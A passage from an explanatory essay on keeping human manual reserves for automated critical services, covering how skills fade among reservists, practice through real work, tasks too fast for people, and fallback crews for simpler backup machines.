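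Reservists might also be out of practice when the country needed them. Someone who trains for ten days a year spends about 4 percent of a working year on the skill. In Park and colleagues' simulation, even 20 percent practice left people with less than half of their original capability, though nobody has measured whether real workers would lose that much. Some reservists may not be available at all. An emergency doctor may be needed at her own hospital, and a retired dispatcher who is 68 today won't be available in 2045.

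Real work would probably keep reservists in better practice than an annual drill. Welfare reservists could check a sample of payments by hand each month. The agency would get useful work for the money it spends on them, and the reservists would learn new rules as they came in. This would be harder to arrange for electricity dispatch.

Some tasks can't be done manually, however much people practice. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing a grid within milliseconds, which people are too slow to do, and accept full automation there if the design includes safety limits and a fallback. Other tasks are slow enough for a person to do but involve too much work for any affordable number of people, as Southwest's schedulers discovered. A country that tried to keep a manual reserve for every such task would waste money and might feel safer than it was.

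For such tasks, the reserve would be people who can start a simpler machine, repair it and decide which customers to disconnect if it can't supply everyone. That is a much smaller group than the people who used to do the work by hand. They would still need to practise on the simpler machine, including at least one drill in which they start it without help from the system it is meant to replace.
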